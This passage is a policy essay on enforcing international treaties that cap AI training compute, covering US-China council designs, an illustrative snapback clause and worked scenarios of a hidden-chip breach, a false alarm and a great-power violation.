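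The council's two founders, the United States and China, could police everyone else fairly effectively. The proposed tools are export controls, economic sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupting a project that is heading towards superintelligence. It is much harder to see how the council could find one of its founders in breach. If both must agree, the accused can block the finding, and if either can decide alone, each can condemn the other whenever relations worsen. Scher and colleagues partly avoid the problem by supporting separate American and Chinese verification, so that each government can check the other's compliance for itself. Each would then know when to stop trusting the other, but this would not produce a verdict that third countries had reason to accept.

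The draft does offer a clear trigger in one part. Developers would need a permit for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and coalition authorities would monitor those runs. Monitors who found a run without a permit would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone intended to cheat. Port officials gained the same advantage when they could check an oil tanker's certificate instead of looking for oil in the sea.

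*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would give more of the decision to technical bodies. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

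That makes a pause quick and keeps diplomats out of it. But the existing institutes are parts of national governments, and an American institute cannot stop a Chinese laboratory. If a government refuses to enforce a pause, the other members still need a penalty and someone to start it. Deciding whether a risk is "unacceptable" also takes more judgement than counting operations, which matters a lot when the auditors come from a rival's government.

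A Chinese official reading these plans would probably object first to the penalties. Restored chip controls would hurt China far more than the United States, whose companies and allies supply most of what China would lose. The United States also left the Iran deal while Iran was complying, and in November 2026, days before Trump met Xi, it tightened its limits on rented compute. The official might conclude that China would accept inspections and a lower ceiling in return for chips that the next president could take away.

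He might also suspect that a freeze preserves the American lead. Scher and colleagues partly answer this by saying that their agreement would cede that lead, and they estimate that the nearest Chinese company was only around six months behind when they wrote. But American firms would keep more chips, and could use them during a freeze to run existing models, which brings in money and military advantage. A council of two would, however, give China formal equality with the United States, which it does not have in the chip trade. Beijing might value that enough to accept the council and object mainly to who controls the chip supply.

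### A model clause

The ten lines below are the author's illustration, and no government or institute has proposed them. They assume an agreement with an inspection Agency and an elected Council of fifteen members.

Under the draft article, a party is in breach if it trains an AI system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, fails to stop such a run by others on its territory within 7 days of notice, or refuses an inspection for more than 10 days. Any party may notify the Council of a breach if it attaches a written finding by the Agency that the breach is highly likely. Within 10 days, three judges named in Annex A rule on whether the notifying party has the right to notify and whether the finding covers the alleged breach. If they do not rule in time, the notification stands. On day 30 after the notification, suppliers withhold the accused party's next quarterly delivery of AI chips, and host states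 halve the compute it may rent. On day 90, if the Agency has not certified a remedy, suppliers stop all deliveries and host states end all rentals. Against a party that designs or makes leading AI chips, the other parties apply the measures in Annex B on the same days. Each stage takes effect unless nine Council members vote to stop it. The accused and the notifying party may not vote, and no member has a veto. A party loses the right to notify when it announces its withdrawal, and for as long as a penalty applies to it. Withdrawal does not end a procedure or a penalty. Penalties end when the Agency certifies a remedy. If the Agency withdraws its finding, suppliers also deliver what they withheld. The article lasts as long as the training limit, and the term of both stops running while a dispute is open, for at most one year in total.

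The first line replaces the vague "significant non-performance" of Resolution 2231 with events that have numbers and dates. A refused inspection is the most useful of the three events, because the Agency can prove it from its own correspondence. The OPCW could similarly suspend Syria for missing a deadline.

Lines 2 and 3 address a gap in the American attempt to trigger snapback in 2020, when nobody had the job of deciding whether a notification counted. If the judges do not rule, the outcome favours the accuser. That would be dangerous if a government's belief were enough to start the procedure, but the procedure requires an Agency finding, so a baseless complaint should rarely get that far. The opposite rule would let a violator's friends win by keeping the judges from meeting. Annex A should also say that judges stay in office until their successors arrive. Otherwise one government could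 empty the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

Under line 7, a violator needs the support of nine of the thirteen voters to avoid a penalty. Only two other countries supported Russia and China when they tried to keep sanctions on Iran lifted in September 2025. The rule also prevents a single rival from imposing a penalty, as any permanent member of the Security Council could do to Iran after a valid notification. However, it requires large powers to give up the veto, which they have rarely done on matters they care about.

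Line 8 would have settled whether the United States could still use snapback after leaving the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and it blocks the route Canada took out of the Kyoto Protocol. A state could try to abuse the line by accusing an opponent first, so that the opponent loses its right to complain. But the accused state keeps that right until the first stage takes effect, which gives it 30 days to file its own complaint. The last line addresses the problem the E3 faced in 2025, when they hurried to use snapback because their right to do so would expire before Iran's limits did.

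The Agency is the weakest point because the sanctions depend on its finding that a state has broken the agreement. A state that wanted to disable the clause would therefore attack the Agency's budget, appointments or access. The parties could fund the Agency several years in advance and let a simple majority appoint its director, but these measures would not ensure that it could find a hidden data centre.

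### A clear breach

Suppose a state that imports all its AI chips cannot account for 1,000 of them. The Agency orders an inspection of a warehouse on 1 March, and the state refuses.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 March | The refusal has lasted more than 10 days, and another party notifies the Council |
| 22 March | The judges' deadline passes |
| 11 April | The state loses its next quarterly delivery and half its rented compute |
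| 10 June | If it has not remedied the breach, it loses all deliveries and all rented compute |

The procedure does not require proof of training. But 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, so a run that began on 1 March could have ended by the day of the notification, and no penalty could undo the training.

Line 9 causes a problem here too. If the state opens the warehouse in May and it is empty, the state is no longer refusing access, but the 1,000 chips are still missing. The Agency should certify a remedy only when it has found the chips or established what happened to them, and the parties would have to write that into the definition of "remedy". Otherwise, a state could hide the evidence before letting the inspectors in.

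### A false alarm

Suppose a faulty monitoring device makes a company's permitted use of an existing model look like a prohibited training run. The Agency finds a breach highly likely, and the government of the company's main foreign competitor notifies the Council on 1 May.

The company can clear itself by showing inspectors its logs and perhaps its code. Because these might reveal something valuable, the competitor's government has a reason to complain even if it doubts the finding. The Agency would therefore have to keep that government's nationals off the inspection team. It could also rerun a small part of the recorded work on a computer inside the company's building and take away only a yes or no on whether the results match.

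If the Agency withdraws its finding by 30 May, the accused state loses nothing under the clause. If the correction takes until mid-June, suppliers deliver one quarterly batch late. A state with a million chips and deliveries of 100,000 a quarter would be temporarily short by around 10 percent, and could absorb that and stay in the agreement.

A notification could do harm beyond the legal penalty, because suppliers might react to it immediately, much as Nvidia held back deliveries to Southeast Asia well before the new American rule's deadline. The clause could forbid governments to restrict sales before day 30, but it could hardly force a nervous company to ship. Keeping the notification confidential until the judges have ruled would reduce the risk if nobody leaked it.

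### A breach by a great power

China and the United States are vulnerable to different penalties. If China blocked inspectors from a military data centre, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could restore controls they have operated for years. China would be unlikely to sign an agreement that included Taiwan as a party, so American licensing rules would probably have to cover Taiwan's chip factories. China would meanwhile rely on its existing chips and its own factories.

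If the United States were the violator, line 6 would replace the chip penalties with the measures in Annex B, perhaps a ban on exports of gallium, graphite and rare earths. China could impose most of that alone, so the clause would add something only if other suppliers joined in, and it is hard to imagine Japan or Australia cutting off minerals to an ally that helps defend them. Washington would need nine votes to stop the procedure lawfully, but it could tell its allies to ignore it.

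Some American allies might not side with the United States in a dispute over an AI agreement. In 2020, thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, refused to recognise the American notification meant to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Still, refusing to support a doubtful American claim harmed them much less than imposing sanctions on the United States would, and a finding against the United States would mostly damage its standing and give its critics at home an argument.

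A great power would take most seriously the threat that its rival will stop observing the limit. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention already gives a state in a two-party treaty something close to a right to do this after a material breach. An AI agreement would need to restrict that right, because otherwise one disputed training run would restart the race. One version would let the notifying power, from day 90, train systems up to the size that the Agency finds the violator has trained.

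Ninety days is a long time if one side is only six months ahead, so a violator might still expect to gain. A shorter period would leave less time to correct a false finding, and a mistake could lead to a second prohibited run. Scher and colleagues think such runs could end in human extinction, so for them a matching run would add a second danger without removing the first. The threat would deter a government that wanted the limit to hold, but it would do little to stop one that had decided to race and needed only a few months without interference.
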